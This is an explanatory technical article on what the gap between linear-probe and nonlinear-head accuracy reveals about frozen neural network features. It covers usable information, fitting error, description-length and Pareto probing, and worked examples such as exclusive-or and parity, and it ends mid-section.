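# What the Gap Between Linear and Nonlinear Probe Accuracy Shows About Frozen Neural Representations

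## Linear probes, nonlinear heads and the gap between them

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The property might be a word's part of speech, the animal in a photograph or the loudness of a recording. The larger network's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the probe predicts accurately on inputs outside its training data, the network's activity carries information about the property in a form that this kind of probe can use.

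Researchers often train two probes to predict a property from the same activity. One can compute only linear functions, and the other has a small amount of nonlinear capacity. Researchers compare the scores for evidence of whether a linear function can recover the property, whether recovering it takes a nonlinear function, or whether the property is missing.

### Activation vectors and frozen features

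A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list, called the layer's activation vector for that input. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, so a layer turns a dataset into a cloud of points, one for each photograph, word or recording. For example, the audio half of CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text descriptions, turns each clip into a vector of 512 numbers. Many networks instead produce one vector per word or image patch, and a pooling step, often plain averaging, merges these vectors before probing.

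The network under study is called the backbone. Freezing it means holding its weights fixed while the probe trains, and the activation vectors it then produces are its frozen features. Without freezing, training the probe would also change the backbone's features to suit the labels, and the score would describe the changed network. Freezing also saves computation, because the features need computing only once. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) could run about 100 training images per second through one large image network, compared with about 6,000 per second when they read stored features from disk.

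### How the two probes work

Write *h* for the activation vector. For a label with several classes, the linear probe computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and *b* contains one offset per class, so *Wh* + *b* gives each class a score that is a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to the correct class. When the label is a number, such as loudness, the probe is a single weighted sum plus an offset, and training usually lowers the squared error. Alain and Bengio point out that fitting the softmax probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

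A nonlinear head is usually a perceptron with one or two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the one-layer version, with the offsets left out, as

softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*))

The matrix *W*₁ turns *h* into a list of hidden values, ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and *W*₂ turns the result into class scores. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, making the head a linear probe. Because of the ReLU, each hidden value is zero on one side of a plane through the points and grows on the other side, so the head can combine several planes into a bent boundary.

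Training a nonlinear head is not a convex problem, so the result can depend on the random starting weights and the training settings. Alain and Bengio thought it "premature" to use multi-layer probes at all because of the loss of convexity. Even a modest head can also have many more parameters than a linear probe. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) used a linear probe with 513 parameters and a head with 64 hidden units and about 32,900 parameters.

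Both probes have to be scored on examples that neither trained on. A linear probe can almost always fit random binary labels perfectly when there are fewer examples than about twice the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, that limit is roughly a thousand examples, and a perfect training score on fewer would not show that the representation encodes the labels. Researchers therefore fit the probe on one part of the data, use a second to decide when to stop training, and report the score on a third. Martel and colleagues split their speech data 80/10/10 and kept all of each speaker's recordings in the same part, so that familiar voices could not inflate the test score.

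In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the probe's dataset, the backbone and the backbone's training data, so the score is never a property of the backbone alone.

### Linear separability

Red and blue dots on a sheet of paper are linearly separable if a straight line can divide the sheet with all the red dots on one side and all the blue dots on the other. In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in more dimensions it becomes a hyperplane, which is usually just called a plane. Equivalently, if a rubber band is stretched around each colour, the sets are separable exactly when the areas inside the two bands do not overlap.

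If the red dots form a cluster at the centre and the blue dots form a ring around them, no straight line can separate the two groups, although they are easy to tell apart by eye. A nonlinear head with a few hidden units can enclose the cluster with several straight segments.

A linear boundary seldom separates real features perfectly, and it separates any small set of points in a high-dimensional space too easily. Linear readability is therefore more useful as a matter of degree, measured by how well a linear function of the features predicts the label on held-out data.

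### The gap as a number

The gap is a subtraction:

gap = held-out score of the nonlinear head − held-out score of the linear probe

Both probes must use the same frozen features, labels and data split. The gap is measured in percentage points of accuracy or as a difference in *R*², the share of a numerical label's variation that the predictions account for. The table below gives invented scores for three yes-or-no labels on photographs of birds. Each label splits the photographs evenly, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

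| Label (invented example) | Chance | Linear probe | Nonlinear head | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken by day or by night | 50% | 94% | 95% | +1 |
| Odd or even number of birds | 50% | 58% | 91% | +33 |
| Camera's serial number odd or even | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 |

The labels "day or night" and "serial number" have the same gap, but probes can read the first almost perfectly, while the second seems to be absent from the representation. The gap therefore means little without the linear and nonlinear probe accuracies and the chance level.

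Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, reports a real pair of this kind from protein models. Raju trained probes to tell human proteins from *E. coli* proteins, with 200 sequences of each. On ProtMamba's features, the linear probe scored 0.498 and the nonlinear head 0.505, both at chance. On OpenFold's, they scored 0.843 and 0.863. Both gaps are small, and Raju diagnoses ProtMamba's features as uninformative and OpenFold's as linear. OpenFold's gap of 0.020 is about eight sequences out of 400, and the linear score alone had an uncertainty of the same size, so that gap is indistinguishable from zero.

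The gap can also be negative. A nonlinear head with enough hidden units can match any linear probe, so with unlimited data and perfect training it would never do worse. With limited data, it can fit chance patterns in the training set and do worse on new data. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a study of how audio-language models encode the manner of speech rather than the words, compared the two probes at 19 layers across four models. The gap ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 percentage points, with a mean of −1.0.

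### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces the method in language research to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the internal states of a translation network. Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes for image networks at about the same time and gave probes their name.

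Their main experiment used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. They fitted separate linear probes to the raw input and to the output of each of the network's 16 blocks to predict the same classes. The error on validation images was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 77% about halfway and 31% after the last. It fell at every step but one, where it rose by one point. Separability also rose gradually in Inception v3, another image network.

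That rise looks odd in light of information theory. A layer computes its output from the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the input photograph. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run. In their view, deep networks turn information into a form that is convenient to compute with, and a linear probe measures how convenient that form is. Later work formalized this idea as usable information, the drop in uncertainty about a label that a given family of predictors can achieve.

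Two details limit what the experiment shows about labels in general. First, the probes predicted the same classes that the backbone had learned to output, and training encourages the last layer to make those classes linearly separable. It does not do this for labels that were not used in training. Second, layers can increase separability without being trained. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

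Language researchers disagreed about which kind of probe to use. According to Hewitt and Liang, the early papers used linear functions, but by 2019 perceptron probes were at least as popular. Supporters of simple probes wanted to find information that is easy to access. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, quoted by Belinkov, also worried that a complex probe may infer features the network itself does not use. Other researchers argued that useful properties might be encoded nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe would miss them, and that the two kinds of probe tended to show similar trends anyway. Reporting both scores avoids having to choose a probe, but the difference between the scores is hard to interpret.

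### The two common readings

Researchers take a large gap to mean that the label is present in the frozen features but not linearly readable. Raju states that if the nonlinear head does much better than the linear probe, the information lies on a curved surface in feature space. Martel and colleagues write that the gap "quantifies encoding non-linearity".

Their results on CLAP show how the rule works and how easily it can lead to too strong a conclusion. For reverberation time in a large music collection, the linear probe reached an *R*² of 0.76 and the nonlinear head 0.80, so they call the encoding nearly linear. For the spectral centroid, the average of a sound's frequencies weighted by their strength, the linear probe scored −0.06 on the same collection and the head 0.84, so they infer a curved arrangement. They then converted the centroid from hertz to semitones, a logarithmic scale,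 and retrained the probes on the same features. The linear probe reached 0.82 and the head 0.90, so the change of units shrank the gap from 0.90 to 0.08.

Curvature may not fully explain the large value. Always guessing the average gives an *R*² of zero, and a well-fitted linear probe with tens of thousands of training examples should not do much worse. But on three of the five datasets, the linear probe's *R*² for the centroid in hertz was below −1. This suggests that training stopped far from the best linear fit, perhaps because predicting values in the thousands of hertz requires much larger weights than small training steps can reach. If so, part of the gap comes from how the probe was fitted rather than how the features are arranged.

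Researchers take a near-zero gap, with both scores well above chance, to mean that the backbone has already arranged the classes so that a plane separates them. A recent example is *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which looks for signs of misconceptions in the frozen features of language models. It scores probes by macro-F1, an average over classes that counts rare classes as much as common ones. On a dataset of 565 examples, the nonlinear head scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons and never beat it by more than 0.012. The paper calls this consistent with linear accessibility, but adds that a larger probe or more data might still reveal nonlinear structure. On its second dataset, with 15,384 examples, the head scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The two datasets also have different labels, so size may not explain the different results,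 but a head trained on only a few hundred examples is a weak test for nonlinear structure.

### Other quantities with similar names

The gap defined above compares two trained probes at the same place in the same network. Several recent papers use "gap" for other differences. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), the "decodability gap" is the difference between probe accuracies at two positions inside a vision-language model. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the "representation–readout gap" is a probe's accuracy minus the model's own multiple-choice accuracy. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) calls a similar difference the "deployment gap". In a 14-billion-parameter model, a probe recovered a point of grammar perfectly, but the model's behaviour scored 0.792. Gaps between a probe and the model's behaviour concern whether the model uses what the probe can extract, and they can be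 large even when a linear probe recovers the label perfectly.

The measure most easily confused with the gap between two trained probes is the "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which also subtracts a linear score from a nonlinear one. Its linear score, however, involves no training. Billa feeds a middle layer's activations directly into the model's output layer, which picks the next word, and counts how often the right word ranks first. For the nonlinear score, a trained perceptron first corrects the activations. On prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the best scores for the language model Gemma-2-2B were 28% without the correction and 100% with it. Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but also notes that the untrained score measures alignment with one particular linear projection. If the answers were linearly separable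 along a direction that the output layer does not use, Billa's probe gap would be large while the gap between two trained probes would be near zero.

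## What the gap measures: information available to a limited reader

Common interpretations of the gap depend on distinguishing the information that frozen features contain from the information that a linear probe can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same distinction. Information theory defines both kinds of information precisely and shows how much of a measured gap can come from how the probes were fitted.

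### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

The entropy of a label *Y* measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the features:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit. A yes-or-no label with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label with 16 equally common values has an entropy of 4. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the features *X* are known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

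I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe is a tool for estimating this quantity. (They write it I(T;R), with *T* for the label and *R* for the representation.) Nobody can compute H(Y|X) directly, because it depends on the true probabilities p(y|x), but a trained probe provides an upper bound. If the probe assigns the probabilities q(y|x), its average log loss on new data is

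H_q(Y|X) = H(Y|X) + average KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative, so H(Y) minus the probe's loss cannot exceed the mutual information. For English part-of-speech tags, the label entropy was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on features from the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. The features therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag, subject to sampling error.

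A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound on mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the features encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy because the two are no different in terms of mutual information.

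If they are right, the linear probe has no special status. Both probes bound the same mutual information, and since H(Y|X) is the same for both, the difference between their losses is the difference between their KL divergences. The gap then shows how much worse the linear probe approximates p(y|x), and a researcher who wants only the mutual information can ignore the linear score.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of this argument, which is that BERT's features hold exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does, provided no two sentences produce the same vectors. BERT computes the features from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they cannot add information. No information is lost either, because someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the vectors to the sentence. The same would be true of an untrained network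 that kept all sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues call looking for syntax in BERT's features "nonsensical" under this definition, since the answer is known in advance. They thought researchers really wanted to know how easy the information is to extract, but they left that for others to define.

### Scrambled features with the same information

Rearranging features with an invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged, however badly the function tangles the classes. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed how much linear readability can still change. A linear classifier on the raw pixels from the top halves of handwritten digit images was about 85% accurate. They then passed the pixels through a network that is invertible whatever its weights, so its output kept all the information in the pixels.

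When they trained this network to match its features for the top half of a digit with those for the bottom half, linear accuracy rose above the pixel baseline. When they trained the same architecture to make linear classification as hard as possible, linear accuracy fell below the baseline. They also suggest a thought experiment in which each image is losslessly compressed into a PNG file. The file's bits contain the whole image, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on them than on the pixels.

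Mutual information is therefore the same whether a linear probe can easily decode the label or an invertible function has scrambled it. *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018) was an early attempt to measure linear separability and mutual information with the labels separately. It used a linear classifier's accuracy as a proxy for the first and the accuracy of a network with 200 hidden units as a proxy for the second. But both scores depend on what a restricted set of functions can compute. The 200-unit network, for example, would extract almost no label information from an encrypted image, even though encryption would leave the mutual information unchanged.

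### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made that restriction part of the definition. They start with a predictor family *V*, which is a set of functions that take in the features and output probabilities for the label. All linear probes form one such family, and all perceptrons with a given number of hidden units form another. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach from the features, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. Usable information is the difference:

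I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family *V* must include predictors that ignore the features, so that having the features can never make the best prediction worse. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero when the features and the label are independent. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

For a numerical label, *R*² is a special case of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that if each predictor outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on a linear function of the features, usable information equals the best linear *R*² times the label's variance. The same algebra works when the centre is a nonlinear function, so the gap in *R*² equals the gap in usable information divided by the label's variance.

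Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with intercepted messages. An opponent's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computation could break the code. But the usable information in the encrypted text is close to zero for a family of ordinary language-processing functions. Decrypting the messages adds no Shannon information about the plans, but it lets those functions predict them.

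Processing can raise usable information because it can perform computations that the predictors in the family cannot. Suppose a function *t* decrypts the text and a predictor *f* in the family reads the result. Someone who had only the encrypted text would need *t* followed by *f*, a combined function that may lie outside the family. If the family already contains every such combination, processing with *t* cannot help. For example, multiplying the features by a matrix never increases the information that a linear probe can use, because the probe could have included that matrix in its own weights. A layer with a ReLU can increase that information, which is how linear readability could rise through the layers in Alain and Bengio's experiments.

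### The gap in bits

With unlimited data and perfect training, the gap in log loss is a difference between two amounts of usable information:

gap in bits = I_head − I_linear = H_linear(Y|X) − H_head(Y|X)

The second equality holds because both probes output fixed class probabilities through their offsets when their weights are zero, so H_V(Y) is the same for both and cancels.

In the earlier example of a red cluster inside a uniform blue ring, with equal numbers of red and blue points, the label has 1 bit of entropy. No linear probe can do better than ignoring the position, so the linear usable information is 0 bits. A head with enough hidden units gets close to 1 bit, so the gap is about 1 bit. If a layer then adds each point's distance from the centre as a third coordinate, a plane separates the colours and the gap disappears, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

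*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same thing in real features, taken from networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. To isolate what the features encode about geometry, the paper used linear regression to subtract everything that a linear function of chemical composition could predict. It then tested how well two methods could predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what remained. Linear regression got an *R*² of about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, got between 0.68 and 0.95.

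The paper calls this inflation by the nonlinear probe and recommends linear probes for features processed in this way. That makes sense if the aim is to check that the linear subtraction worked. But the signal the trees detected was real, because the subtraction had left nonlinear traces of the composition in the features. The same features therefore had about zero linearly usable information about the composition and a large amount that trees could use.

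A gap in bits therefore always depends on which two probe families are compared. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) asks which nonlinear families are defensible, since an unrestricted one can produce a positive result through its own capacity. It proposes that a probe family should be stable under changes to the features' coordinates that leave the network's computation the same. Linear probes meet this requirement when the features are multiplied by any invertible matrix, because new probe weights can undo the change.

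Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, extend the idea to comparisons between networks. They measure the similarity of two representations by how well predictors in *V* can reconstruct each from the other, and prove that similarity cannot fall when the family grows. Two layers can count as different when *V* contains only linear maps but as the same when it also includes nonlinear networks. They also define a conditional version, I_V(Z→Y|W) = H_V(Y|W) − H_V(Y|Z,W), which measures how much usable information about *Y* the features *Z* add for predictors in *V* that already have access to the features *W*.

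They tested this on layers from 58 trained image networks, using three nested families: rotations, rotations with rescaling, and general linear maps with an offset. The larger family gave the higher similarity for every pair. Because all three families are linear, the experiment does not show how much a nonlinear family would add. It also included no Transformers.

They also show that if two representations are interchangeable for predicting fine-grained classes, they are interchangeable for predicting groups of those classes, provided that the probe family can compute the grouped prediction. Linear probes do not satisfy this condition. When three clusters lie in a row, a linear probe can identify which cluster a point belongs to but cannot separate the outer two from the middle one. Merging two classes can therefore create an accuracy gap that was absent with the original labels.

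### What finite data adds to the gap

Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, and a trained probe is rarely the best one. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a probe *f* on new data, and L* for the lowest loss its family can reach. The excess risk is the amount by which the trained probe misses that target:

excess = L(f) − L*

The loss of each trained probe is then L* plus its excess. Subtracting the head's loss from the linear probe's gives

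L(linear) − L(head) = [L*(linear) − L*(head)] + [excess(linear) − excess(head)]

The left side is the gap in loss, which is positive when the head has the lower loss. The first bracket is the difference in usable information when the loss is log loss. The second bracket depends on the number of examples and how well each probe was trained. A finite test set adds some noise to both losses.

When the head's family contains every linear probe, its best loss cannot be higher than theirs, so the first bracket is zero or positive. A negative gap must then come from fitting error or sampling noise. Suppose the best losses are 0.50 bits for linear probes and 0.40 for heads. With a few hundred examples, the excess might be 0.05 for the linear probe and 0.20 for the head, so the measured gap is 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05. With the same features and a hundred times as many examples, the excesses might shrink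 to 0.01 and 0.03, and the gap would be 0.51 − 0.43 = +0.08.

Some nonlinear heads cannot reproduce every linear probe. Two hidden ReLU units per class are enough to copy any linear probe, because a number equals its positive part minus its negative part. But a head with 64 hidden units cannot copy every linear probe for a thousand classes, and boosted trees output step functions, so they can only approximate a slope. Strong weight penalties can also exclude some linear solutions. In these last three cases, the gap could be negative even with unlimited data.

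Fitting error can also make a gap too large, as the linear probe's excess risk probably did for CLAP's spectral centroid in hertz.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) provides direct evidence that fitting error matters in ordinary probing. The study split the error of linear probes on 169 vision backbones into components. It estimated the error due to limited probe data by comparing the probe's error on its own training images with its error on images that the backbone had seen in pretraining but the probe had not. For the best backbones of earlier years, the largest source of error was that the classes were not linearly separable enough. For the more recent ones, it was limited probe data, even though the probes trained on the full ImageNet training set.

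The number of labels can change which of two representations scores higher. With all the labels, a linear probe on one large ResNet reached 76%, against 74% on a vision Transformer. With three labelled images per class, the ResNet scored 37% and the Transformer 63%. Dubois and colleagues used only linear probes, but a nonlinear probe on the same features will usually need at least as much data.

Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample supports the same conclusion. The bound grows with the family's ability to fit random noise and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

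Even with one probe, the measured gain in information from one representation to another can be negative. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, BERT's features must in theory be at least as informative about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. For Turkish, though, the probe's loss was 0.36 bits on BERT and 0.23 bits on fastText. The researchers attribute such negative differences to fitting error.

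Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later made the definition depend on the amount of data. They measure how much the features improve the predictions of a learner that has seen a particular dataset, and plot this improvement against dataset size. When the learner had very few examples of labelled grammatical relations, it predicted the labels worse with BERT's features than without them. As the dataset grows without limit, their measure approaches usable information for the learner's model family.

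### Why accuracy and log loss can disagree

Usable information is a difference in log loss, but most papers report the gap in accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the probe ranks the correct class first, while log loss depends on how much probability the probe gives that class. The invented example below uses 100 test cases with a yes-or-no label.

| Probe (invented example) | Probability given to the correct class | Accuracy | Log loss | Accuracy gap | Gap in bits |
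|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.90 on 90 examples, 0.40 on 10 | 90% | 0.27 | – | – |
| Head A | 0.99 on 90 examples, 0.40 on 10 | 90% | 0.15 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Head B | 0.99 on 95 examples, 0.001 on 5 | 95% | 0.51 | +5 points | −0.24 |

Head A makes the same mistakes as the linear probe but is more confident when it is right, so its advantage shows up only in the log loss. Head B gets five more examples right but is almost certain of the wrong answer on the five it misses. Each of those errors adds about 10 bits to its log loss, and together they outweigh its gains elsewhere. Overfitted heads often behave like this, and Head B would look like a success in a paper that reported only accuracy.

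With unlimited data, the gap is also guaranteed not to be negative only when it is measured in the loss that the probes minimize. This is usually log loss, and the head with the lowest log loss is not necessarily the most accurate one in its family. The accuracy gap can therefore be slightly negative even without fitting error. Reporting log loss alongside accuracy takes almost no extra computation, since the probe already computes the probabilities.

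### From two probes to a whole curve

The gap compares only two of many possible probes, and the size of the nonlinear probe is usually arbitrary. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposes training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The paper compares representations by the area under this frontier, up to a fixed complexity limit.

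For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These measures can't be used to compare linear probes with perceptrons, so for that they shuffled the training labels and recorded how accurately each kind of probe could memorize them. Selectivity also uses random labels, but it subtracts the test accuracy on them from the accuracy on the real labels. For each combination of language, features and task, they trained 50 perceptrons with between zero and five hidden layers.

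They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone is enough. Looking only for the most accurate probe is ordinary work on the task and reveals little about the features, while looking only for the simplest favours one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. For English part-of-speech labels, a lookup table built from the training data was already 86% accurate, and the simplest perceptrons did about as well as the most complex. The frontier was almost flat and the gap was small, largely because the task was easy.

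Full dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, gave a clearer trade-off. For English, the area under the frontier was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. For Marathi, which has a very small training set, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 to 0.25.

The curve also shows how large the head must be before accuracy improves. Two labels might both have a gap of 10 points with a 1,000-unit head. If 16 hidden units are enough to close the gap for one label, a small nonlinear function of the features predicts it. If accuracy on the other label rises only once the head can memorize most of its training set, the gap is much weaker evidence about how the features are arranged. But the shape of the curve depends on how complexity is measured, and *Pareto Probing* describes the choice of measure as an open problem.

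### Counting the cost of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in a single number of bits. Suppose Alice has a dataset's features and labels, Bob has only the features, and Alice wants to send him the labels in the shortest possible message. If Bob also had Alice's trained probe, sending a label to which the probe assigns probability *p* would take −log₂ *p* bits, and the total would be the probe's log loss summed over the dataset. Bob does not have the probe, so the message length must also account for it.

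One method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges more for weights that need high precision. The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a small first block of *t*₁ labels at a cost of log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of classes. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

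online code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

A probe that learns from few examples produces a short code because it predicts well early on. Voita and Titov roughly doubled the data at each step, from 0.1% of the dataset to 100%.

Their most striking example uses the bottom layer of the language model ELMo, which gives each word a vector that does not depend on context. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers to predict parts of speech, and another to predict tags assigned to words at random. Accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%. The vector identifies the word, which determines its random tag but not always its part of speech, since that can depend on context. But the variational code was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones, because the probe needed far more capacity to memorize arbitrary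 pairings. The method also removes unneeded hidden units, and from two layers of 1,000 it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Voita and Titov used online code length to compare labels and layers, but it can also compare a linear probe with a nonlinear head. Subtracting the head's code length from the linear probe's cancels the first block. The difference is then the gap in bits per label at each training size, multiplied by the number of labels in the next block and summed over all training sizes. If the training data doubles each time, half of the labels are encoded by probes trained on the other half, so the larger training sizes count most. A head that overtakes the linear probe only near the end can still have a longer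 code despite its lower final loss, which makes the ordinary gap positive and the difference in code length negative.

Description length also depends on the researcher's choices. *Pareto Probing* notes that the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights explicitly depends on which weights the researcher assumes are likely beforehand. Pimentel and Cotterell object that the total description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so totals from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

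*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) instead fixes a target loss and counts the examples needed to reach it. Ordinary probing fixes the number of examples and measures the result, so both methods measure points on the same learning curve. If the target is below the lowest loss any linear probe can achieve, a linear probe will not reach it with any amount of data, but a nonlinear probe may reach it with a few thousand examples.

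## Label arrangements that a linear probe misses and a small nonlinear head finds

More data cannot make a linear probe accurate when every linear function of the features predicts the label badly. The smallest example is exclusive-or. Suppose two coordinates of the frozen features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equal +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is their product, *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, so it is +1 when the coordinates match and −1 when they differ.

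### Exclusive-or

The four combinations are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. A line that cuts off the corner (+1, +1) can label that corner +1 and the other three −1, which is right for three of the four corners. The segment joining the two +1 corners crosses the segment joining the two −1 corners, so no line gets all four right, and the best linear accuracy is 75%.

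A fitted linear probe is less accurate than the best line, because training minimizes log loss rather than the number of mistakes. A logistic regression with the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 gives the correct label a probability of 73% at three corners but only 5% at (−1, −1), so its average loss is 1.44 bits. A probe with zero weights gives every label a probability of 50% and has a loss of 1 bit, and all other weights give a higher loss. On the balanced population, logistic regression therefore learns zero weights and performs at chance.

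In a finite sample the corners are rarely equally common, so the weights are small but not zero. The probe's accuracy on new data can then be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on which corners are overrepresented in the sample.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear probe cannot achieve a lower log loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean feature vector. In exclusive-or, both class means lie at the centre of the square. The "if" half holds because log loss is convex, so a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, a constant guess with that score does at least as well as the probe. The result covers every convex loss but not accuracy, so a line can still classify 75% of exclusive-or points correctly.

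A nonlinear head needs only two hidden units, because the sum ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂) equals 2 when the coordinates match and 0 when they differ. Its accuracy is 50 points higher than the fitted linear probe's and 25 points higher than the best possible line's. Adding *x*₁*x*₂ as a third coordinate closes the gap without adding information, as the distance from the centre did for the red cluster and blue ring.

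### Twelve months on a circle

When the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order, 30° apart, a month at angle θ has the features (cos θ, sin θ). A linear probe can classify all twelve correctly. If each class's weights are its own month's coordinates, the class score is the cosine of the angle between that month and the input, which is largest for the correct month.

The same probe fails to separate odd months from even months. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so it can only separate one run of neighbouring months from the rest. Labelling January odd and the other eleven months even gets 7 of the 12 right, and no line does better. Logistic regression doesn't find that line, because the odd months and the even months both average to the centre of the circle, so it learns zero weights again.

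The same counting argument applies to polynomial heads. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of features multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most 2*d* times around a circle, so a linear probe, which has degree 1, can change sign at most twice.

| Label for the same twelve points | Label changes around the circle | Best line | Lowest degree that separates |
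|---|---|---|---|
| June or any other month | 2 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| First or second half of the year | 2 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| 31 days or fewer | 10 | 8 of 12 | 5 |
| Odd or even month | 12 | 7 of 12 | 6 |

The features are the same in every row, but the gap ranges from zero to almost its largest possible value. The gap therefore depends on the labels as well as the features, so calling a layer "nonlinear" because of a large gap makes sense only if the labels are specified.

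### Heads that are too weak

A quadratic head solves exclusive-or. It also separates a cluster from a ring around it, because the boundary can be the circle *x*₁² + *x*₂² = *r*². If a second ring, outside the first, has the same label as the cluster, the head needs degree 4. When the task is to tell odd months from even ones, a quadratic head can classify at most 8 of the 12 correctly, and a fitted one stays at chance.

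Parity extends exclusive-or to *k* features, each +1 or −1, and the label is their product. A polynomial head needs degree *k* to compute it. Any product of fewer features leaves at least one out, and flipping that feature reverses the label without changing the product. On a balanced population, every lower-degree term therefore has the same average in both classes, and a head of degree *k* − 1 learns nothing. With ten features, a linear probe and a degree-9 head would both score 50%, the same as if the features held no information about the label, even though they determine it exactly.

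Lee and Kondor, in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed these limits on artificial data. They hid two ±1 features in 64 dimensions with a random linear map and a shift. A linear probe predicted their exclusive-or with an accuracy of 0.501, and a full quadratic head with an accuracy of 1.000. They also tested circles on which the label alternates 2*N* times, with *N* from 2 to 8 (the odd and even months correspond to *N* = 6). Heads of degree *N* scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points, while heads of degree *N* − 1 stayed at chance and could not fit the 2*N* training points.

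The number of hidden units limits what a ReLU perceptron can fit, much as degree limits a polynomial. The parity of *k* features of ±1 alternates as their sum rises, and *k* hidden units are enough to build a zigzag that follows it. Training may still fail to find the weights that produce this zigzag.

### A hierarchy of polynomial heads

Lee and Kondor require a probe family to stay stable under changes of coordinates. They base this requirement on comparing two language models whose scores for every possible next word match on every input.

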